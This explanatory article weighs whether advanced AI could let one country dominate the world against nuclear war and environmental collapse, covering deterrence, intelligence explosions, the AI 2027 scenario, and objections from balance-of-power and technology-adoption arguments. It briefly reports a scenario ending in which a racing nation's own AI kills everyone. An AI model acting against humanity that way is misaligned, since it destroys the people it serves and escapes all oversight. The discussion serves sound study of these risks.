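# Whether AI could let one country dominate the world, compared with the risks of nuclear war and environmental collapse

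## What would count as domination, nuclear catastrophe and environmental collapse

People who study international security and AI risk disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could let one country dominate all the others. Some researchers and officials think the country with the best AI could use it to speed up its research, industry and weapons programmes until no rival could resist. Others expect rivals to copy the technology, or expect nuclear weapons to restrain the leader as they restrain great powers now. Some people take the prospect of domination seriously but still think that nuclear war, or the breakdown of the natural systems that supply food and water, is the greater danger.

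These dangers are hard to compare partly because the terms for them are loose. "Domination" can mean having the biggest economy or ruling the planet. "Nuclear war" can mean the use of one bomb or two thousand, and "environmental collapse" can mean a ruined fishery or the end of industrial civilisation.

### Four degrees of power

In its weakest sense, domination means producing the largest share of world output. The United States already does this, with about 25%, according to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. That share gives the country a lot of influence but little power to make others obey, since the countries that produce the rest can trade with each other. The essay focuses on a far more extreme case, in which one country grows to produce over 99% of world output. That country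 might be able to control the others without fighting, though the essay does not address whether they would use force to stop this from happening.

Military superiority is the ability to defeat any rival in a conventional (non-nuclear) war. A country can have this and still be unable to dictate terms to a nuclear-armed opponent.

A much more demanding definition of domination is the ability to coerce any rival on its core interests. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives territorial integrity and the survival of the regime as examples of such interests in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that offers career advice. A country with this much power could force any other government to hand over a province or step down. No country can do that to a major nuclear power today.

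Complete control is the far end of the scale. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) provides a good model for it. A "singleton" is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any internal or external threat to its own supremacy and can effectively control major matters such as taxes and territory. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the term, meant it to be broad enough to include both a world dictatorship and a democratic world republic.

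A country that could coerce every other country could order them all to disarm, which would bring it close to controlling them. But it could also coerce them without controlling them, because forcing a government to sign a treaty takes much less power than running its country or stopping every possible challenger for decades.

Much of the debate uses another of Bostrom's terms, decisive strategic advantage. In his 2014 definition, which Forethought quotes, an actor has one if it holds "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Being able to gain a lesser degree of control doesn't count, but a country could have the advantage and decline to use it. The advantage required also changes over time. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry on the EA Forum, points out that a weapon that would have conquered the world in the year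 1000 might achieve little now. It adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than the power to destroy. This matters for the comparison because more than one country can already destroy its enemies, but none can rule all of them.

### Why nuclear weapons limit the strong

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act by convincing it that acting would leave it worse off or be too unlikely to succeed. Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear attack.

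Suppose country A has fifteen times country B's economy and a much better army, but B has 100 nuclear missiles. If A attacks without warning and destroys 95 of them, B can use the other five to destroy five of A's cities. If A's leaders can foresee this, they will not attack, and B's leaders know it. B's safety comes from the few missiles that A cannot be sure of reaching, so the total on each side matters less than how many would survive an attack. To prevent retaliation, A would need a disarming first strike, an attack that destroys or disables all of B's nuclear forces before B can use them.

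The same logic limits what A can demand in peacetime. Suppose A wants one of B's provinces. B can respond with moves that raise the risk of nuclear war a little at a time, and B probably cares more about the province than A does. Winter-Levy says such contests depend more on a balance of nerves than on a balance of power. His real-life case is the United States and Russia, whose economies differ by about the ratio in the example. The United States also has stronger conventional forces, but there are still real limits on what it can make Russia do.

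Winter-Levy grants that even under nuclear deterrence, nuclear-armed states still compete, pressure each other and might go to war. But deterrence limits how far one state can coerce another, roughly to the point where a government fears for its survival. He and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think that as long as this limit holds, even very large gains from AI will not necessarily let one major power dominate another. If AI removed the limit, they think a state could become unrivalled in its ability to threaten and coerce.

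### What kind of AI the argument is about

The argument that AI could let one country dominate the world is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses a slightly higher standard, the most competent humans. It cites a 2023 survey in which experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts now put this much sooner, and a few researchers say AGI already exists.

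Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest the gap could be as wide as the one between people and frogs. A superintelligence's abilities are the hardest part of the subject to reason about, because the people estimating them are by definition much less capable than it is.

An intelligence explosion is a period of accelerating progress in which AI speeds up its own improvement. AI systems help engineers build a better AI system, which helps more with the next one, and each round takes less time than the last. The loop can involve software alone, or it can also include designing better chips and building more factories to make them. Rendall and colleagues think that the heavy use of AI coding agents in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of an intelligence explosion. People disagree about whether the loop would keep accelerating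 or run into bottlenecks.

An intelligence explosion would let one country dominate only if that country gained a lead over its rivals and kept it. If two countries went through one at the same time, both would become far more powerful, but neither would gain on the other. Technological diffusion, the spread of technology to rivals through trade, copying, spying or independent work, makes a lead harder to gain and keep. A rival that cannot catch up might also start a preventive war to stop the leading country from becoming stronger later.

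### One bomb, a regional war, a full exchange

A single nuclear detonation in a city would be a national disaster on a scale few countries have known. The two bombs the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 caused more than 200,000 immediate and short-term deaths, according to *The impacts of war on health, human rights, and the environment*, and most of today's weapons are much larger.

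*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies study that the US Congress requested, provides useful reference scenarios for anything bigger than a single detonation. They are an exchange of 150 warheads between regional nuclear powers, a strategic exchange of 400, and an exchange of 2,000 between major nuclear powers. A regional nuclear war, for instance between India and Pakistan, is roughly the 150-warhead case, and a full exchange is the 2,000-warhead case. Even a full exchange would probably not use every weapon, since the study's expert committee found that a country was more likely to use around half of its weapons than all of them.

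For the rest of the world, these levels differ mainly in whether the harm reaches countries that were not bombed. Nuclear winter, a global cooling caused by soot, could spread the harm that far. *Public health and nuclear winter* explains that burning cities may send smoke into the stratosphere, the layer above the clouds. No rain falls there to wash the smoke out, so it would stay up for years, spread around the globe and block sunlight. Harvests would then fail far from the war. Some scientists use the term only for cooling so severe that summers become as cold as winters, while others include milder declines in temperature and rainfall.

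It is uncertain how large a nuclear war would have to be to have global effects. Members of the National Academies committee said that only the larger scenarios would be likely to lift particles into the stratosphere with global effects, and that for smaller wars it would depend on the context, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes of extinction, cites one estimate that more than two billion people would die after a war between India and Pakistan, while another team expects less soot and less severe outcomes. A 150-warhead war might therefore cause a worldwide famine or a disaster confined to its region.

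### From damage to collapse

Environmental decline has no clear starting point, and it is easy to move from one level of harm to another without noticing. Environmental damage is harm to the climate, soils, water or living things that societies withstand, though with losses. It can be severe and even permanent, as the loss of a species is, while governments, markets and hospitals keep working.

The collapse of some societies means that the state, the food supply and ordinary trade stop functioning in certain countries or regions, while the rest of the world can still send help or take in refugees. The same drought might count as damage in a rich country and cause collapse in a poor one, since the outcome depends on reserves and institutions as well as rainfall.

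Global collapse is the loss of much of the world's economic and technological capability in most places at around the same time, leaving no functioning societies outside the collapse to help with recovery. Scientists commonly describe how the Earth might move in that direction using planetary boundaries, which are proposed safe limits for nine Earth-system processes, and tipping points, which are thresholds past which part of the Earth system changes in a self-sustaining way. Both describe the condition of the planet, so crossing one is evidence of danger to societies but does not by itself show that they would collapse.

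Nuclear winter would be an environmental disaster too, but it belongs with nuclear war, because whoever prevents the war prevents the cooling.

### Deaths and permanent loss

There are two ways to measure how bad these outcomes would be, and the simpler is to count deaths. A global catastrophe is an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity, or more than 800 million people at today's population, though some authors set other thresholds. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki together killed about one four-thousandth of that number. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan would pass the threshold under the highest estimates of famine deaths, but might not under the lower ones.

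The other measure is what humanity permanently loses. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. The idea comes largely from Bostrom, whose *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) illustrates it with a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because only extinction removes everyone who might have lived afterwards. Most people think the reverse, and they are right if only the deaths are counted. Bostrom calculated that 10<sup>16</sup> lives could be lived on Earth if a billion people lived on it at any one time, for about a century each, over the billion years it may stay habitable.

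One can reject that sum. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that it is controversial whether early extinction would be enormously bad, or bad at all. Some ethical theories give little or no weight to people who will never exist, and others care far more about preventing suffering than about adding happiness. She adds that people who hold such views are still likely to count some outcomes short of extinction as existential catastrophes, such as a totalitarian takeover that technology makes possible.

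*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) describes two possibilities besides extinction. Civilisation could collapse and never recover, or it could survive but remain stuck in a terrible form, which Ord calls an "unrecoverable dystopia". Greaves gives three examples without extinction that match the three dangers compared here. In one, nuclear war reduces the survivors to subsistence and advanced civilisation never returns. In another, extreme climate change permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support. In the third, an oppressive regime takes permanent control of the world.

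One country could come to dominate the world with almost no bloodshed. Suppose its AI disabled every rival's weapons overnight and the other governments surrendered within days. This would not be a global catastrophe, because hardly anyone would have died. But it would be an existential catastrophe if the new rulers were cruel and nobody could ever remove them, because most of the people who will ever live might then live under their rule.

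Both conditions have to hold. A world government that ruled well would not qualify, however it came to power, and neither would a vicious one that fell after thirty years. Bostrom gives a reason to fear that a bad one would last. When an ordinary state goes wrong, competitors overtake it, neighbours may invade, some of its people leave, and better-run societies show the rest that life could be better. A world state would face none of these pressures because there would be no other states. Lock-in is the term for a state of affairs that becomes very hard to reverse in this way.

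Permanence is hard to use as a measure, though, because nobody can observe it. Greaves points out that someone living just after a global takeover could not know for certain that it was permanent. Claims about permanent collapse have a similar weakness. Bostrom himself thinks one might expect survivors to rebuild civilisation eventually, even after a global thermonuclear war, so anyone who predicts permanent collapse has to explain why the survivors would fail. The choice of measure can decide the ranking before anyone looks at the evidence. A full nuclear exchange is far worse than a bloodless takeover when measured by expected deaths, but the takeover could easily be worse when measured by permanent loss.

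### The position in late 2026

As of December 2026, no country has a decisive strategic advantage. The United States and China lead in AI, and Rendall and colleagues stress that both have nuclear weapons. Seven other states also have them: Russia, the United Kingdom, France, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) estimated that there were about 12,187 warheads worldwide in January. Russia and the United States hold most of these, so a country that won the AI race outright could still face a nuclear power, such as Russia, that was never a leading contender in it.

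## The view that AI could give one country control of the world

The argument that AI could let one country dominate the world has six steps: (1) AI comes to do most research and labour; (2) one country reaches that point first; (3) its lead grows, or at least lasts long enough to matter; (4) it turns the lead into economic, military or cyber superiority; (5) its rivals cannot stop it; and (6) its leaders choose to use their power. Most people who hold this view argue at length for the middle steps and say little about the last one.

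### From automated research to control

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls the technology he expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, he imagines 100 million virtual geniuses, including 10 million each working on military strategy, drone manufacture and weapons research. He thinks one or two more years of progress at the current rate would probably be enough to produce such AI. As evidence of this progress, he says AI models already write most of the code at major AI companies.

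Writing code is only part of research, which is itself only part of all labour. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to solve robotics, so that robots could do the remaining work. Robot factories would then multiply, and he thinks the leading economy could plausibly grow by tens of per cent a year.

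Being first to build such AI only matters if the lead is wide. *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), gives one reason it might be. AI models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing all at once, so the group that reaches one important threshold first may reach many first. Aschenbrenner expected American companies to be well ahead by default, but he thought China could build power stations faster than the United States and steal the key algorithms or even a finished model.

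The lead could then grow through an intelligence explosion. Amodei warns in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that this could give the leader a "runaway advantage". Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months might be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, because AI could go from roughly human level to far better than humans in that time.

Aschenbrenner expects a century of military progress in less than a decade, including hacking that cripples an enemy's forces, swarms of autonomous drones, and kinds of weapon that nobody has thought of yet. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two levels of advantage that such weapons might bring. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in most ways, though their nuclear deterrents would still work. A state might gain this dominance from an AI cyberweapon that could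 suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would have escaped nuclear deterrence altogether, for example by building an impenetrable missile defence, and could impose its will on its rivals.

Aschenbrenner thinks the leading country could probably destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival used them. Amodei grants that nuclear deterrence might still work against a country of geniuses, but he doubts that anyone can rely on it. He adds that if AI propaganda and surveillance were good enough, one country might take over another so gradually that there was never an obvious moment for a nuclear response. Some people hope that defences will improve along with attacks, but Amodei replies that only a country with comparable AI could build those defences.

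The last step, the choice to use the power, gets the least attention. Aschenbrenner writes of a "terrible temptation" that would be hard for anyone to resist. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who helped write the *AI 2027* scenario, compares the situation to the years when only the United States had nuclear weapons. He recalls that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union in 1947, while America could still win. Alexander says the logic was sound, though he is glad nobody followed it.

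This example counts against the argument as much as for it. The United States had a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in history for four years and did not use it to take over the world. Victory in 1947 also probably would not have been automatic, since the American stockpile was only about a dozen bombs. Bostrom discussed the same case in *Superintelligence* (2014) and thought that governments hold back partly because they are unsure of winning and partly for moral reasons. An AI advantage that promised a quick and bloodless victory would weaken both reasons.

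### What happens when the steps are multiplied

The argument works only if all six steps hold, so its conclusion is less likely than any one of them. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate how much less likely it could be. Each percentage is the chance that a step holds if all the steps above it do.

| Step | Moderate speed-up | Fast intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| AI does most research and labour | 80% | 80% |
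| One country gets there clearly first | 80% | 80% |
| Its lead grows or lasts long enough | 50% | 90% |
| It converts the lead into superiority | 60% | 90% |
| Rivals cannot stop it | 50% | 80% |
| Its leaders use the power | 50% | 50% |
| All six | about 5% | about 21% |

In the middle column, every step is at least 50% likely, but the conclusion is only about 5% likely. Even if every step were 90% likely, the conclusion would be only 53% likely. If any step is impossible, the argument fails.

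The last column shows why estimating each step separately would be a mistake. A very fast intelligence explosion would change three of the estimates at once, because it would make a lead last longer in practical terms, make it easier to convert into weapons, and give rivals less time to react. A person's view of how fast AI could improve itself may affect their answer more than all their beliefs about military strategy.

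Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can mislead in other ways too. Almost any prediction looks unlikely if someone divides it into enough steps, and the product covers only one route to world control. Amodei's gradual takeover is a different route, which would add to the total probability. A country could gain a great deal of power even if one of the steps failed. If rivals could still retaliate with nuclear weapons but could do little else, the leader would have subnuclear dominance, which is less than control of the world but far more power than any country has now.

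### How big a lead, and whose

Bostrom's book set out the argument before there was any obvious race between countries. He asked whether a single company or government project could get far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage. His answer depended on how far the next project lagged behind the leader and how long AI would take to go from human level to far beyond it. In past technology races, the lag was typically a few months to a few years. If AI made the transition in days or weeks, the leader would probably finish before any other project had started. If it took decades, several projects would go through it at the same time. A transition lasting months or years could have either result.

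Later writers mostly have that middle case in mind and apply it to countries. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the American lead over Iraq in 1991. Amodei's 2026 estimate is also about three years, and he thinks a nation that far behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

These estimates depend on how much AI speeds up research. If military technology advanced ten times faster, a two-year lead would equal 20 years of ordinary progress, about the gap Aschenbrenner sees between the two sides in the Gulf War. If it advanced twice as fast, the same lead would equal four years, and armies often fight with equipment older than that. Amodei's comparison needs an even bigger speed-up. Several centuries of technology separate the Marines from the swordsmen, so three years would have to equal hundreds of years of ordinary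 progress.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario of an AI race between the United States and China, in which American companies hold 70% of the world's AI computing power and China holds 10%. By August 2027, the leading American company's AI has made its research 25 times faster, while China is two months behind with only a tenfold speed-up. American defence officials start to wonder whether a six-month lead would leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". *AI 2027* concludes that such a race will end in war, a deal, or the weaker side's effective surrender.

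The scenario has two endings. In the first, the United States keeps racing and its own AI kills everyone. In the second, a small committee of company leaders and officials controls the American superintelligence, which makes a deal with China's. Neither ending involves one country conquering another. The scenario shows that the steps can fit into one coherent story, but it can't show that they are likely.

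Aschenbrenner gave dates for his forecasts, and Philipp Dubach checked some of them in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. Dubach found him more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. For example, Aschenbrenner had expected governments to tighten security around AI, but the United States loosened its export controls. This matters because the later steps of his argument, about what rivals and leaders would do, are mostly about politics.

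### A lead for the democracies, or for nobody

People who accept most of this argument disagree about what to do. Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to win. He thinks a treaty would be unstable because temptation and fear of the other side would drive each side to break out of it. He also thinks a comfortable lead would give the democracies time to slow down and make their AI safe. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article in a US military journal, likewise urges the "Free World" to win the race, but warns that a winner would still face existential risks.

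Amodei has supported democracies leading in AI since *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where he proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply of AI chips, keep them from its adversaries, and use AI to gain military superiority. The coalition would also offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, and its rivals would eventually find it better to accept the offer than to compete. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the position democracies held when the Soviet Union fell.

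His later essays worry more about the winners. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger, but puts democracies with advanced AI second. A drone army needs very few people to run it, so a democratic government could turn one on its own citizens without needing thousands of soldiers to obey. AI companies are on his list as well, including by implication his own. He still thinks democracies should have these weapons, within limits, because he sees no other way for them to resist autocracies. (Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the chip controls he recommends, since they hold back its Chinese competitors.)

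In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, calls the entente strategy fundamentally flawed and against American security interests, whatever one's ethical views. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state that built and controlled a superintelligence would threaten the survival of every other state, whatever its own form of government. They expect rivals to respond by threatening sabotage.

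The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, also opposes letting one country win. In July 2026 it called for an international deal to delay superintelligence until 2040, with companies in several countries moving towards it slowly and openly, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its staff still believe a race could produce a single winner, which is one of their main reasons for wanting to prevent a race.

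### The Spanish conquests and the Gulf War

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a nation with the only superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than 200 men. These are probably the best historical examples of a small force bringing down an empire.

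But better weapons were only part of the reason. In 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan and killed hundreds of his men, even though the Spanish had steel, horses and guns. He took the city the following year with tens of thousands of local allies, mainly from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. By then smallpox had killed a large part of the city's population, including the new emperor. Pizarro arrived just after a civil war had split the Inca empire, and an independent Inca state still survived in the mountains until 1572.

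Someone defending the comparison could reply that a superintelligence would be better than Cortés at finding allies and exploiting divisions. This is a good reply about allies but a weaker one about disease, which the Spanish did not plan or understand. A modern aggressor could release a disease on purpose, but it would have to protect its own people. A more important difference for this argument is that the Aztecs could not attack Spain, whereas a nuclear-armed state close to defeat could destroy its enemy's cities.

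The 1991 Gulf War is a closer match because both sides had modern armies. Aschenbrenner points out that Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, which was dug in, and that the American-led coalition had no great advantage in numbers. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technology such as guided bombs, stealth aircraft and sensors that worked through dust and darkness.

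The case shows that a moderate lead in technology can produce a very one-sided battle. But the coalition had bombed Iraq's forces for more than five weeks before the ground war began. It had months to assemble its troops in Saudi Arabia, and it fought in open desert, where its sensors and aircraft worked well. Its soldiers had trained for years with weapons already built in large numbers. A country whose AI has just designed a better weapon still has to make it, test it and train people or machines to use it.

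The war also had a limited aim, to force Iraq out of Kuwait. The coalition stopped once it had done so, and Saddam Hussein remained in power another 12 years. When the United States did overthrow him in 2003, the invasion took weeks but the insurgency afterward lasted years, so even a decisive battlefield victory didn't give the winner control of the country. AI surveillance and robot police might make an occupation much easier, as Aschenbrenner and Amodei both fear, but the Gulf War provides no evidence about that. It also provides none about how a nuclear power would behave as it faced defeat, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

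### What governments and security officials say

Governments talk about winning the AI race, but they rarely say that the winner would rule the world. The best-known exception is Vladimir Putin, who told Russian students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would become the ruler of the world, though he added that he didn't want anyone to have a monopoly. The Chinese government's plan from the same year sought leadership in AI rather than control of the world, and aimed to make China the main global centre of AI innovation by 2030.

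The fullest American statement is the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026). Its title refers to when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world, and the White House asks whether AI will cause a second divergence. It says the Trump administration is laying the groundwork for "American AI dominance" through innovation, infrastructure, deregulation and technology exports, and quotes the president's promise that America will win the race. "Dominance" therefore seems to mean having the leading industry and the biggest market share, which is much closer to the weakest sense of domination than to complete control. The White House also admits that AI's future effects are uncertain, and concentrates on what it can measure today.

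The Industrial Revolution gives some reason to doubt that AI would let one country control the world. It made a group of countries far more powerful than the others, and many of them used that power to build empires. But Britain, which industrialised first, never controlled the other industrial powers, and the United States and Germany eventually overtook it.

Security officials sound less certain in private than politicians do in speeches. For OpenAI, Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior figures, including a former US national security adviser and the director of Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. None was confident that they could predict how AI would affect international security. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, said decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers.

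Many of those interviewed thought the decisive factor would be how well armed forces and institutions put AI to use. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared a military that can't absorb AI to a person at a feast with their jaw wired shut. This is a serious objection to the claim that a lead in AI would bring military superiority, and some recent evidence supports it. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026), Charles Ferguson, a film-maker and technology investor, argues that the United States lost its war with Iran that year because it relied on expensive, obsolete weapons, despite having the world's most advanced AI industry. A Pentagon plan from December 2025 aimed to produce 300,000 drones by 2027, while Ukraine expected to make ten million in 2026 alone. Ferguson thinks AI favours major powers over small ones, but he expects two AI superpowers, the United States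 and China.

A superintelligence might be able to fix slow procurement, or build weapons without the old institutions. Whether it could do so before rivals caught up depends on how abruptly AI improves. Pruet and colleagues describe two extremes. If AI's abilities rise gradually as countries put more resources into it, a country that is behind has little reason to panic. But a small lead could become decisive almost at once if those abilities jump. They say nobody yet knows whether a country with ten times its adversary's AI computing power would make scientific discoveries decisively faster.

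## The view that no country will dominate through AI

Most people who doubt that AI will let one country dominate the world still expect it to change a great deal. They have three main arguments. States tend to ally against any state that might rule them all. The countries that gain most from a general-purpose technology are those that use it most widely, which may not include the country that invented it. And a country that can defeat an enemy may still be unable to govern it.

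If no country can dominate through AI, governments may be racing for an advantage that doesn't exist. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether the winner of an AI race could completely dominate the losers. The paper points out that a race needs a finishing line, which AI would have only if it gave the winner a decisive strategic advantage. There is no "GDP race", for example, because GDP growth has no finishing line. Without a decisive advantage for the leader, the countries that fell behind could resist it together and might eventually catch up.

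### Coalitions against the strongest

Balance-of-power theory starts from the fact that no world government protects states from one another. Leaders can't be sure what their neighbours will want in ten years, so they have to worry about what those neighbours could do. When one state becomes strong enough to threaten the others, they build up their own forces or form alliances, even with governments they detest. European powers formed seven coalitions against France between 1792 and 1815. Winston Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, offered Stalin help on the day Germany invaded the Soviet Union.

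A coalition can be much bigger than the state it opposes. If one country grew to produce 40% of world output, the others would together still produce 60%. To dominate them, that country would have to divide them or outgrow all of them combined.

John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, argues in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that great powers seek as much power as they can get, because the safest position is to have no rivals. But he thinks global hegemony, the domination of every other great power, is practically impossible, mainly because of "the stopping power of water". To conquer a great power on another continent, an army has to cross an ocean, land on a defended coast and keep itself supplied. The Allies managed this in Normandy in 1944, but they had a base in Britain and control of the air, and most of the German army was fighting the Soviet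 Union. Mearsheimer thinks the most a state can realistically hope for is to dominate its own region, as the United States dominates the Americas, and to stop other states from dominating theirs.

Mearsheimer allows one exception. A state could become a global hegemon if it had clear nuclear superiority, meaning that it could devastate its rivals without fear of retaliation. He thinks this is unlikely, because the rivals would do almost anything to restore their deterrents. Aschenbrenner, however, expects superintelligence to provide such superiority. Someone could therefore accept Mearsheimer's whole theory and still believe that one country could dominate the world through AI, if they thought AI could remove its rivals' ability to retaliate.

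Balancing has also failed more often than the European examples suggest. William Wohlforth and colleagues (2007) studied eight cases from more than 2,000 years of international politics and found no general tendency towards balance. In China, the state of Qin conquered its six main rivals between 230 and 221 BC, after earlier alliances against it had collapsed. Coalitions fail because each member would rather let the others do the fighting, and because the strongest state can bribe or frighten members one at a time.

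No coalition formed against the United States after 1991 either, when it was far stronger than any other country. Some theorists say other countries didn't feel threatened enough, while others say the American lead was too large for a coalition to overcome. If the second explanation is right, coalitions can balance against a moderately strong state but not an overwhelming one, so a coalition against an AI leader would have to form early. The coalitions against Napoleon lost repeatedly for more than a decade before they won, and opponents of an AI leader might not have that long.

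### Invention and adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that general-purpose technologies such as electricity give the advantage to the country that spreads them through the most industries. These technologies have uses throughout the economy, but they take decades to raise productivity much, because thousands of firms have to reorganise around them. Spreading them depends more on a large supply of ordinary engineers than on a few brilliant scientists. Ding thinks most people misunderstand how such technologies change the balance of power, because they assume that a country rises by inventing something important and dominating the new industry while the profits are high.

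One of his cases is the rise of the United States in the late nineteenth century. Germany had better science and came to make most of the world's synthetic dyes, the high technology of the day. British engineers had invented many of the machine tools used to cut metal precisely. But American firms used such tools far more widely to make interchangeable parts, first for guns and later for sewing machines, bicycles and cars. American colleges trained large numbers of mechanical engineers, and engineers agreed on standard sizes for parts such as screw threads, so methods spread easily between industries. By the First World War the United States had the most productive economy in the world.

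Ding's argument suggests that a country with the second-best AI models could come out ahead if its factories, hospitals and armed forces used them better. This is a good reason to doubt that being first is enough, but a weaker reason to doubt that any country will dominate, because the same country might be best at both invention and adoption. Ding's evidence also comes from industrial revolutions in which people adapted the new technology. If AI systems could do the work of ordinary engineers, a country might no longer need to train people for it.

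The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that AI, too, will spread slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which they also call transformative. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that readers won over by a disappointing new model might not have understood the argument. It is mainly about what happens after a model leaves the laboratory, so impressive models don't refute it.

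Narayanan restated the argument in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July 2026. He describes four stages: models improve, companies turn them into products, some people adopt the products early, and organisations then restructure around the technology. He thinks the last stage takes decades and has barely begun, even in software engineering. When factory owners first got electricity, they replaced the steam engine with an electric one and left the belts and shafts in place, which achieved little. They took 40 years to work out that portable power let them lay out the whole factory differently.

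As newer evidence, he cited his team's tests of models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy had risen sharply, but reliability, which includes whether an AI agent succeeds consistently and copes with small changes, had improved by only five or ten percentage points. He rejected the idea that the first country to reach some AI milestone would collect the economic rewards. No single milestone would bring them, he argued, because hospitals, laws and firms would still have to be adapted.

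Narayanan added that his framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. He thought companies could achieve this in the laboratory but doubted that superintelligence would follow automatically, partly because AI was still much better at tasks with checkable answers. He said language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections between fields that lead to great discoveries. In an August essay listed in *at a glance*, he and Kapoor used two case studies to argue that AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research.

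In the autumn, AI then produced a series of major mathematical results. These weaken what Narayanan said about creativity, since long-standing open problems usually need new ideas. They weaken his main argument less, because a computer can't check a battle plan or a hospital reform the way it can check a proof. He has kept the framework, and discussed it in October on The Ezra Klein Show, in an episode called "Intelligence Isn't Power".

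The argument that AI will be adopted slowly applies to armed forces as well as companies. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that even if a breakthrough came overnight, a military would have to test it, rewrite its doctrine and change its bureaucracy. It would be especially slow where a mistake could start a nuclear war. But a country doesn't need to reorganise its whole economy to become dangerous. A few thousand people with a new cyberweapon might be enough, so slow adoption in offices and hospitals is only limited reassurance about war.

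### Winning without ruling

The third argument would apply even to a country with overwhelming military superiority. Armies can destroy things and kill people, but political control requires a population to pay taxes, obey officials and refrain from helping rebels, year after year. Winter-Levy thinks people who talk about decisive strategic advantage tend to confuse military power with political control.

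He gives Vietnam and Afghanistan as examples. The United States had more than half a million troops in Vietnam at the peak, and far better technology than its opponents, but it failed to build a South Vietnamese government that could survive without American soldiers. The last American combat troops left in 1973, and North Vietnam took Saigon in 1975. In Afghanistan, American air power and local allies drove the Taliban from Kabul in about five weeks in 2001. The Taliban retook the city in 2021, when the government that the United States had spent twenty years building collapsed within days.

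North Korea shows a different limit. Winter-Levy says the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times its economic power but can't make it do much against its will. He thinks nuclear deterrence is the reason. Deterrence is only part of the explanation, because North Korea was already hard to coerce before its first nuclear test in 2006. It had artillery within range of Seoul and a powerful neighbour, China, that didn't want it to collapse. Still, as Winter-Levy points out, sanctions and cyber operations have a poor record against nuclear-armed states in general.

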